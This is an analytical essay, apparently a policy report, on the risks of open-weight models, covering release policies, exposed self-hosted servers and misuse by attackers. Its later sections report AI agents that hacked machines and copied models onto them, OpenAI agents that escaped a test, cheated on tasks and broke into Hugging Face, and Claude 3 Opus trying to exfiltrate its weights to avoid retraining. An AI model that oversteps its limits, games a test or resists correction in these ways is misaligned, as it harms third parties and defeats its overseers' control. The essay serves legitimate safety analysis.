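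A less obvious weakness is that DeepSeek explicitly requires a safety margin only at L3, and the capability needed to count as L3 rises as closed models improve. Once the leading closed models are far past a red line, an open-weight model could reach that line and still be L2. DeepSeek would still have to carry out a red-line analysis, and the committee would presumably refuse approval, but the explicit requirement for a margin would not apply when it was most needed. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a margin at L2 as well.

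Outsiders will also find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the lines between its tiers. ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep safety promises that conflict with profit. Such a conflict is easy to imagine here, because a model good enough to be L3 would also attract the most attention and customers.

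### Conditions that do not depend on other models

Perhaps the main weakness of DeepSeek's policy is that other developers can change the comparison by releasing their own models. One remedy is to judge every model by the same absolute standard. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can demonstrate that doing so is safe. The proposal responds to the same problem, in which one company may withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes a similar one with little testing.

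Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might be able to help people make weapons, while an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on a combined set of general benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons knowledge, as they partly acknowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But under a standard that counts only the risk a release adds to that of models already public, the less cautious company would set the baseline for everyone else.

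Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

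Approved downloads are the weakest part of this plan, as the LLaMA leak showed. Stricter checks and security requirements would help, but a single leak is enough to make the weights public. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave the provider's machines, though its users still depend on the provider.

Özcan and colleagues also leave the hardest part of their proposal, developing the thresholds and tests, to government AI safety institutes, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They do not say what test result would move a model from one level of access to another. They recognise that the institutes have different priorities and that formal international standards take a long time to write. Until such standards exist, each company will probably continue to set its own.

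Tse and colleagues give a more complete procedure in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer decides about the weights.
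- **Red:** the model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends the release.

This would close the gap that L1 leaves in DeepSeek's policy, because a model that crosses a red line is in the red zone even if a more dangerous one is already public. Tse and colleagues still use comparisons with other models to decide how much testing a release needs, which seems a better use of them. A model far behind the frontier gets a simpler evaluation, but the red lines still apply to it.

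An absolute rule may sometimes require a developer to withhold a model when this does almost nothing to reduce harm. In the example with novices, withholding the 43% model would not stop anybody from using the 45% one. The rule is worth this drawback mainly if other developers follow it too. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, which suggests some movement in that direction. But a company that expects its competitors to publish anyway has little reason to withhold its own models.

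The framework's limits are not completely fixed either. Tse and colleagues would set them by weighing three sources of danger (the settings in which people will use the model, the people who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do) against society's ability to absorb harm. That ability depends on things like good cybersecurity and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore become acceptable after defences improve. They also recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of releases has changed the appropriate limit.

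Allowing for defences is reasonable, but it is harder with open weights, because a developer can limit a hosted model to countries that are prepared for it but can't do the same with published weights. If hospitals in one country update their software within days and those in another take years, the release reaches both at once. A developer that takes resilience seriously would have to consider the places least able to cope, and fewer models would then be in the green zone.

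## Self-hosted models in practice: exposed servers and recorded misuse

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek tried to predict how people would use their models after release. These predictions are hard to check because nobody outside can monitor a model on a private machine. Most of the evidence comes from servers that careless owners left open to the internet, and from security companies that watched attackers or recovered their files.

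### A census of open servers

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published a census of self-hosted models that anyone on the internet could use. They looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and Ollama has no built-in password check.

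SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*.

Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scan only once, while about 23,000 accounted for 76% of all sightings. The scan recorded 7.23 million sightings, or roughly 25,000 a day. If it recorded each host about once a day, a stranger could have used roughly 25,000 hosts on a typical day. The host total may also count some machines twice, because home internet connections often change address.

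The most common model families were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, closely followed by smaller sizes, and most copies used 4 bits per parameter. Such models are far weaker than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so the census provides little information about the open-weight models that did well in government hacking tests.

Just over 48% of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model send requests to other software, for example to run code or search a folder. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk in the census. If a company has connected its model to internal documents and left the server open, a stranger may only have to ask for a summary of them. But the 48% figure shows only that the models can send tool requests. Another program has to carry them out, and SentinelLABS does not report how many hosts had such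 a program connected to anything valuable.

### Who owns the open servers

The researchers also checked system prompts, the standing instructions an owner gives a model, for signs of harmful intent. Reuters reports that they could read the prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm such as hacking, fraud or harassment. They therefore found such prompts for a little under 2% of all the models. On at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, the prompts followed a standard template for switching off safeguards.

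These figures do not measure misuse, since someone may switch off a model's safeguards to write violent fiction or study malware. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs security research at SentinelOne, told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but neither account describes a particular crime or victim.

Most of the owners are probably hobbyists and businesses, though nobody has counted them by purpose. In one classification, 56% of the hosts were on telecoms networks, including those of home internet providers. In another, 32% were on home and telecoms networks and another 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. The home machines tended to store more models but run them less often, as one would expect of hobbyists trying out models.

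A scan of this kind misses any server behind a firewall or a password. This one also missed models running on other software, such as vLLM, which people are more likely to use for very large models, and it could not show what users asked the models to do. Competent criminal groups have good reason to keep their servers private, so the scan probably missed the most dangerous users.

One of the researchers argues in Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* that the numbers show something more significant than badly configured machines. They do show that many people now run models outside any company's supervision. But the danger they show comes mostly from bad configuration, because the census does not include models on properly closed servers.

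### When strangers use somebody else's server

An owner can misuse a model without opening the server to anyone else. An open server creates a separate danger, because a stranger could use it without the owner knowing. The census is therefore a good guide to how many servers strangers could take over, but it can't be relied on to measure deliberate misuse by owners.

Outsiders were looking for exposed servers. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers that their company, Pillar Security, ran between December 2025 and January 2026. They traced part of the activity to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* reports a larger number. Much of the activity consisted of automated requests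 to find out which models a server had, so these totals are less alarming than they sound.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three visitors with more serious plans who used the company's decoys in spring 2026. One directed an automated attack program at a real French auction site, but Zenity blocked the attempt. Another loaded a large collection of hacking tools but gave the model no target. The third sent instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, followed by little more than a greeting.

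In June, the security company Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run a hacking program that was still in development. The program queried the model at each stage of an attack and acted on its answers. All its targets were on private practice networks, and *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) leaves open whether the developer had a legitimate purpose. The program requested seven models by name, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and a version of Llama without refusals. The developer seems to have designed it to work with almost any model, so it did not depend on open weights.

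These visitors brought their own attack software and needed the server only for its model. A server can therefore be useful to an attacker even if its owner hasn't connected it to anything, as long as the model can call tools. SentinelLABS's 48% figure is thus more relevant to hijacking than to theft of the owner's documents.

Clark argues that stolen computing is pushing the cost of AI-assisted hacking towards zero. For small models it was already close to zero, because a suitable graphics card is so cheap to rent. Hijackers probably value the anonymity more than the savings, because using a stranger's server leaves no account or payment record with an AI company. The owner might notice only that the server is unusually busy.

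Hijacking is much easier to prevent than deliberate misuse. Owners can keep their servers off the public internet or require a password, and software makers can make both the default. Neither measure requires model developers to withhold weights.

### Attacks on real targets

Researchers have shown repeatedly that open-weight models can carry out parts of a cyberattack. In October 2026, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. These experiments had no victims, and there is much less evidence of attackers using open-weight models in real attacks.

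Two reports from summer 2026 describe attackers using DeepSeek's models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who targeted organisations in Asia. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) covers groups affiliated with the Chinese state, which more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using AI.

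Neither report is strong evidence that publishing the weights made a difference. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so a hacker who uses its models may be using that service rather than the published weights. Chinese state groups could probably use a Chinese company's models even if the company kept the weights private. The groups may also have had other reasons to step up their attacks, such as new orders or more staff.

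Evidence on closed models is more detailed, mainly because their providers can see how people use them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-backed hackers who used Google's Gemini model. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check attack code. A Chinese group used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably helped hide where its attacks came from. According to Google, though, attackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and solving routine technical problems.

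Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that a single hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to attack at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS learned about the attacks from a copy of his working files, which were on a hacked computer he used to launch attacks.

The table compares the main cases. It includes Android malware because the malware depended on a model while running, whereas most attackers used models to prepare or direct an attack.

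| Case | Model and access | What the model contributed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt on a French auction site (Zenity Labs) | a model on someone else's open server | was meant to direct the attack | Zenity blocked it |
| Chinese-speaking hacker (Poireault) | DeepSeek, possibly self-hosted | coordinated attacks | attacks on Asian organisations |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups (Bloomberg) | DeepSeek, possibly self-hosted | did routine tasks and helped write malware | attacks more than doubled |
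| Lone hacker (Lawfare) | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed | automated parts of his attacks | he hacked at least 14 companies |
| Android malware (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Gemini, through Google's API | read the phone's screen and chose what to tap | Google disabled the assets behind it |
| Criminals' planned mass attack (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | unknown, probably not Gemini | helped find and exploit an unknown flaw | Google may have stopped it in time |
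| Intrusion in May 2026 (Clark) | unknown, out of Sysdig's sight | directed the break-in | the attacker reached an internal database |

No case in the table clearly involves an attacker running an open-weight model on their own server. The two DeepSeek cases and the two in which investigators could not identify the model might.

Google also found that attackers worked hard to get anonymous access to paid closed models. They automated account creation, abused free trials and used intermediary services to get around usage limits. They would have had less reason to do this if free open-weight models had met their needs, which suggests that, up to spring 2026, attackers still got something from closed models that they could not easily get from open ones. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have come out since then, so an attacker choosing a model in December might decide differently.

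According to Lawfare, open-weight models can't yet run whole campaigns by themselves but do speed up the work of experts. That fits the known cases, in which people chose the targets and built the software around the model. It also suggests that better open-weight models will first lead to more attacks by people who already know how to hack.

### Extremists

The evidence on terrorism is even harder to connect to open weights. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against extremists' use of the internet, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks by July 2026 in which an AI system acted as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones or show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

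The organisation also sent harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, did best, so whether a model was open or closed did not explain whether it helped. Two models that outsiders had modified to remove their refusals differed most clearly from the rest, complying with 89% and 100% of the requests. The test asked single questions and made no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent person could probably get more help from the unmodified models too.

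CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Even a small open-weight model can translate a pamphlet or write a hundred versions of it. *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), FAR.AI's account of an event it held during the UN General Assembly, goes further, saying that terrorists increasingly use language models for weapons development and attack planning, and cites New York Times reporting on Boko Haram, an Islamist group in Nigeria. This claim is about language models in general, so it could apply to extremists with ordinary chatbot accounts as well as those with private servers.

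Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and reliable tools to advanced technology, which is a good reason not to expect every small group to train its own models. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would use a small modified model, which is cheap and simple to use once someone else has removed its refusals, and which no provider monitors.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has begun to study this problem. Its August 2025 project plan, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, called the risks "relatively underexplored". Earlier discussions had often reduced them to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands, so UNIDIR planned a separate case study of open-source language models. In November 2026, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examined the growing risk from malicious non-state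 groups and why policy had not kept pace.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center still treat the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) make nine predictions about how AI might enable a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. This is compatible with Tech Against Terrorism's count, because an AI system can help someone plan a shooting or a bombing without giving them a new kind of weapon.

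### Companies that store and run modified models

Hugging Face stores the ready-made models without refusals that Özcan and colleagues describe. Other companies run open-weight models for customers or rent out machines for running them. All of these companies can act against misuse, but some see much more of it than others.

Hugging Face can delete a model or warn people about it, but unlike a company that runs the model as a service, it cannot see how people use the model. A company that only rents out machines usually knows who is paying but not what the customer is running.

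The last two kinds of company have the most influence over very large models. Few criminals own hardware that can run Kimi K3, so one who wanted to use a modified K3 would probably have to rent the hardware or pay someone who had. Tech Against Terrorism argues that companies serving modified models should check customers who use them on a large scale. These checks might deter a fraud gang, but a provider in a country with weak enforcement could attract the customers others turn away. The checks also would not affect someone running an 8-billion-parameter model on a home computer.

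The census shows that this control is uneven. A cloud company can disconnect a dangerous server in its data centre, but a security team usually has no power over a machine in somebody's house. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of the hosts, which makes it harder to find anyone to contact.

Developers also disagree about how much responsibility they keep. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that laboratories are not responsible for every misuse but should anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them. Microsoft said it tests for risks from self-hosted models on the open internet before release. Meta declined to discuss its responsibility for misuse and pointed to the protective software and guidance it offers Llama developers. These can help a business run Llama safely, but a criminal can ignore them. Casper, Kamachee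 and their co-authors consider mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments, which seems right, since a developer can't delete a modified copy from someone else's website. Legal duties vary, but a host can act against a dangerous model even if no law requires it.

### Little harm or little visibility?

There are two explanations for why so few known attacks involve self-hosted models. Attackers may rarely use them, or investigators may rarely find out.

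Misuse of self-hosted models could be much less visible than misuse of closed ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose providers of closed models detect half of the attackers using them, while investigators identify the model used by only one in twenty attackers who self-host. Ten known cases of each would then mean 20 attackers using closed models and 200 using self-hosted ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so we can't tell from the number of known cases which kind of model attackers use more.

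Even good investigators often cannot identify which model was used. Google concluded from textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code that AI had helped with the planned mass attack, but these clues did not identify the model. Scams leave even less evidence, because a fraudulent message contains no reliable sign of which model wrote it. Small open-weight models can write such messages too.

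However, if self-hosted models had enabled a large wave of successful attacks, hospitals and companies would have noticed the break-ins even if nobody could identify the model. The scarcity of recorded misuse is therefore reasonable evidence that open-weight models had not caused an obvious catastrophe by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in fraud or hacking, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of closed models, better-organised criminals or better reporting.

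Timing limits the evidence too. The census ended before the strongest open-weight models came out, and Google's report appeared in May 2026, a month before GLM-5.2. Investigators may take months to understand an intrusion, and prosecutions take longer. The small number of cases known by December is therefore weak evidence of what people were doing with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

Better records would help distinguish between the two explanations. The OALABS case came to light through the hacker's own files, which can reveal misuse of open and closed models alike. If police and security companies routinely recorded which models they found on attackers' computers, and whether those models ran locally or through a provider, they could estimate how often attackers use self-hosted models without monitoring everyone who runs one.

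## AI agents that set up a language model on a new server

In the cases so far, a person decided to run the model, but an AI agent could do so too. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands and returns the results to it, so it can work on a computer for hours without help. Setting up another model is ordinary computer work that involves getting access to a machine with enough memory, copying the files, starting the serving software and fixing whatever breaks.

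An agent that could set up a language model on a new server might create working copies of a model that nobody chose to run or is monitoring. If those copies could do the same, switching off one machine would not stop them. Evaluators call this autonomous replication. An agent would have to steal a closed model's weights, but it can download open ones.

### The first tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested whether four simple agents built at the evaluation group METR could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. One task was to set up GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. None of the agents finished it, though one got part of the way. All four also failed a task that tested whether an agent could get itself running again after a shutdown.

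Kinniment and colleagues did not include the ability to steal weights in their threshold for dangerous replication. That is clearly right for an open-weight model, since its weights are already public.

The same group had already tested early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists "Setting up an open-source language model on a new server" among the tasks, along with phishing and hiring people online. The group found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. However, it could not fine-tune the model and did not test the final version.

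A year later, the results were hardly better. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a task in which GPT-4o had access to a cloud account and had to load an open model and make it available to other programs. It scored 0% on the replication tasks in 100 trials. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts, including one in which the agent had started a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it.

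### Installing a model, copying oneself and surviving shutdown

The GPT-J task tested whether an agent could install a model other than the one it runs on. Success is weak evidence that the agent could copy itself, because that would require its own weights and the software and instructions that make it an agent. Claude, for example, might install GPT-J perfectly without having any way to obtain Claude's weights.

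If an agent runs on an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and can install that model on a new server, it can already do most of what copying itself requires.

Whether a copy can survive shutdown is harder to test. A working copy stops when the machine's owner switches it off, unless it can restart or has already spread to another machine. A test that ends as soon as the new copy answers a question provides no evidence about survival.

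### RepliBench

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the process. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, divides replication into four parts: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power (including the money to pay for it), replicating onto the new machine, and persisting there. The institute tracks 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on those 11. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%.

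The models did best at tasks that involved getting money and computing power, such as buying time from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require. They did worst at installing themselves on the new machine and keeping access to it. This is a little surprising, because identity checks are meant to stop unwanted customers and these models are thought to be good at installing software.

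The 60% figure is easy to misread as the chance that a model could replicate. RepliBench scores each part separately, in simplified form, while a real attempt would have to complete them in sequence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance at each of four stages and the stages are independent. Its chance of completing all four is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. Ten full attempts would give it a 75% chance of at least one success, but each failed attempt might alert somebody. The institute itself thought the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Those figures are now several generations of models old.

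### Copies that make further copies

Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in 2024 that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves, one with 70 billion parameters in 50% of trials and one with 72 billion in 90%. An online critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, objected that the models had done little more than copy files, run them and check for errors. That description is fair, but those steps are most of what installing a model involves. In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded. In both studies, the agents already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so neither study tested whether they could get that access themselves.

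Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) added that step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. At Palisade Research, they set up test machines that each ran a website with one deliberate flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. They told the agent to break in, copy a model and its agent software onto the machine, and start the copy. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests, which excludes cases like the empty web server that fooled OpenAI's grader.

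The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model running the agent | Weights it had to install | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 36% | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 81% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
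| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude models broke in almost every time, so their improvement over nine months came from getting better at installing a model. OpenAI's models improved too, from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

No closed model in this experiment copied itself. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen. In some runs, mostly with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Published weights therefore help an agent that runs on a closed model to set up another model on a new machine, but not to copy itself.

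Air and colleagues point out that the small Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors Qwen, which had a smaller file to move and used two agents, one to break in and one to install. But the researchers did not tune their software for any of the open-weight models, so those models could probably do better.

Refusals somewhat affect the totals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. With an open-weight model, anyone who wants the agent to spread can remove the refusals first.

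The team also tested whether a copy could make another copy. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, and each new copy then made the next, first in Finland and then in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

That chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but it was one demonstration. In laboratory runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second, and 6% for the third. If each copy gets one attempt, the chance of three successes in a row is about one in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

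The targets were much easier than most real ones. They had no intrusion detection or other defences, the agent knew their addresses, and each stored a password in a place where real websites rarely keep one. They also had suitable graphics cards, which most servers on the internet lack. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with such cards would be the main difficulty outside the laboratory. They did not test whether an agent could do this, or whether copies could survive an effort to remove them.

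### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Without being told to, agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it, and attacked Hugging Face in search of help with the test.

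According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded private code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that the agents had tampered with the company's public models. This matters because a corrupted model could reach everyone who downloads it.

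OpenAI's technical report does not describe any agent copying model weights to an outside machine. The agents left a small program on Hugging Face's workers to carry out instructions, while the models that wrote the instructions apparently kept running at OpenAI. The agents had broken into a real company, which is harder than what Palisade's test required, but as far as the report shows, they had not set up a language model there.

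METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had launched all of them as separate runs of the test, so the number of agents is not evidence of self-copying either.

Press and newsletter accounts of the incident used the word "escape", which can suggest that a model moved somewhere else. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, for example, also covers several Claude models that hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments. In these cases, the agents' actions reached outside systems, which is serious, but the developer can still end those actions by stopping the model.

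OpenAI stopped the agents, but slowly. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th. By the 23rd, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible and locked its weights. Six days later they found and stopped one more version. No single company could have stopped the agents if they had been running on downloaded weights on other people's machines.

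The incident does provide evidence about agents' persistence in regaining access to a system. OpenAI had removed some of the agents' access on 5 July after an earlier break-in, and within days other agents found new ways in. But OpenAI was still running the model for them, and surviving the shutdown of the model itself would be much harder.

The incident is also relevant to whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the time of its 2025 report, but researchers have provoked them. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The Hugging Face agents attacked another company just to pass a test. Agents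 that will do that might also copy themselves if a copy would help, though nothing in the incident shows this.

OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. Someone who hosts an open-weight model chooses its software and instructions. OpenAI also expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

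### Would hardware, payment and identity checks stop the spread?

Language models are much larger than ordinary malicious software. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that this size would make it easy to detect a current model spreading secretly, though better hardware may change this. The argument is strong for the largest models but much weaker for small ones.

The table uses Palisade's rental prices for the Qwen models and the late-2026 prices given earlier for Kimi K3. The transfer times assume a steady connection of one gigabit per second.

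| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware | Time to transfer | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | about 54 GB at 16 bits | one A100 | 7 minutes | $700 to $1,400 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 119 GB | two H100s | 16 minutes | $3,600 to $5,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | eight B300s | 3.5 hours | $39,000 to $63,000 |

An agent running on K3 would have trouble hiding. Few organisations own a machine with eight B300s, and those that do usually bought it for a purpose and would notice if something else were using it. Renting one continuously would require a large, steady income. A 27-billion-parameter model costs $1 to $2 an hour to run, so an agent that could earn $10 an hour online could pay for at least five copies of it, but could not pay for one copy of K3.

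Identity checks help mainly against an agent that rents a server openly. They do less when a person launches the agent on purpose, because that person can open the account and pay the bill. Air and colleagues consider such deliberate use, by criminals or states, one of two main threats. The other is an agent that acts on its own initiative. Hardware is a more general limit than payment or identity checks, because an agent that breaks into machines avoids both but still needs graphics cards with enough memory.

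How much it limits the spread depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts before shutdown × chance of success per attempt

The copies die out if each one makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before it is detected. Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At an hour per attempt, a copy has time for 240 attempts. With the 6% success rate of Qwen's third copy, it would make about 14 new copies. If the success rate against real machines were one in a thousand, it would make an average of 0.24, and the spread would soon stop.

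Nobody has measured the real rate, but it is probably far below 6%, because most machines an agent could reach have no suitable card and many have proper defences. The 10-day figure may also be too long, since a language model occupies an expensive card that the owner may want to use. But companies that work with AI routinely move large model files and start new model servers, so one more might not attract attention.

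Hintze also argues that exact copies of a model would not evolve as a virus does, because identical weight files have no variation for natural selection to work on. An agent can still adapt by reasoning, however. Palisade's agents found a different flaw on each machine without any change to their weights.

The hardware limit will also weaken as small models improve. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31 runs. There were too few runs to measure the improvement precisely. Qwen3.6-27B was more successful, and its weights take up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. That fits on a gaming graphics card, so an agent of this kind may not need a data centre.

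## The 2026 companies' letter and the benefits of open weights

If a model is small enough for an agent to install on somebody else's graphics card, a hospital can also install it on its own. On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a group of technology companies defended uses like the hospital's in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X.

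The companies were worried about Washington because press reports had suggested that the White House might ban Chinese open-weight models, and its science chief, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the administration the same week to oppose a ban. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes a founder who expected a ban to kill "hundreds of companies" instantly, and a White House official who called the reports "baseless speculation".

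### What the companies asked for

The signatories want policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules. They don't ask for every model to be open. They expect cheap, specialised models to do most everyday work and frontier models to handle the hardest problems.

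The companies concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that it is also risky to rely on a few closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They never explain what would make a restriction timely instead of premature, so somebody could sign the letter and still think Moonshot should have kept K3.1 Pro private.

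### Who signed, and what they sell

The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the leading closed developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were missing. More than 50 companies had signed within days. By August, Microsoft's copy listed about 270 names, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

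Many of these companies make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and sell tools to people who build on them. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) calls this "commoditizing the complement," meaning that a company gains when something its customers need alongside its product becomes cheap. Microsoft led the effort behind the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but in 2024, when it had $13 billion in OpenAI, its chief executive was still describing proprietary models as critical to safety. The Center for AI Safety notes that some signatories also use Chinese open-weight models.

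Anthropic has the opposite interest, since a ban would remove some of its cheapest competitors. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed their safety claims and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

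### Brooks's case against precaution

Ben Brooks had made the strongest version of the argument about concentration a year earlier, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He criticized what he saw as an emerging consensus among AI companies to publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed.

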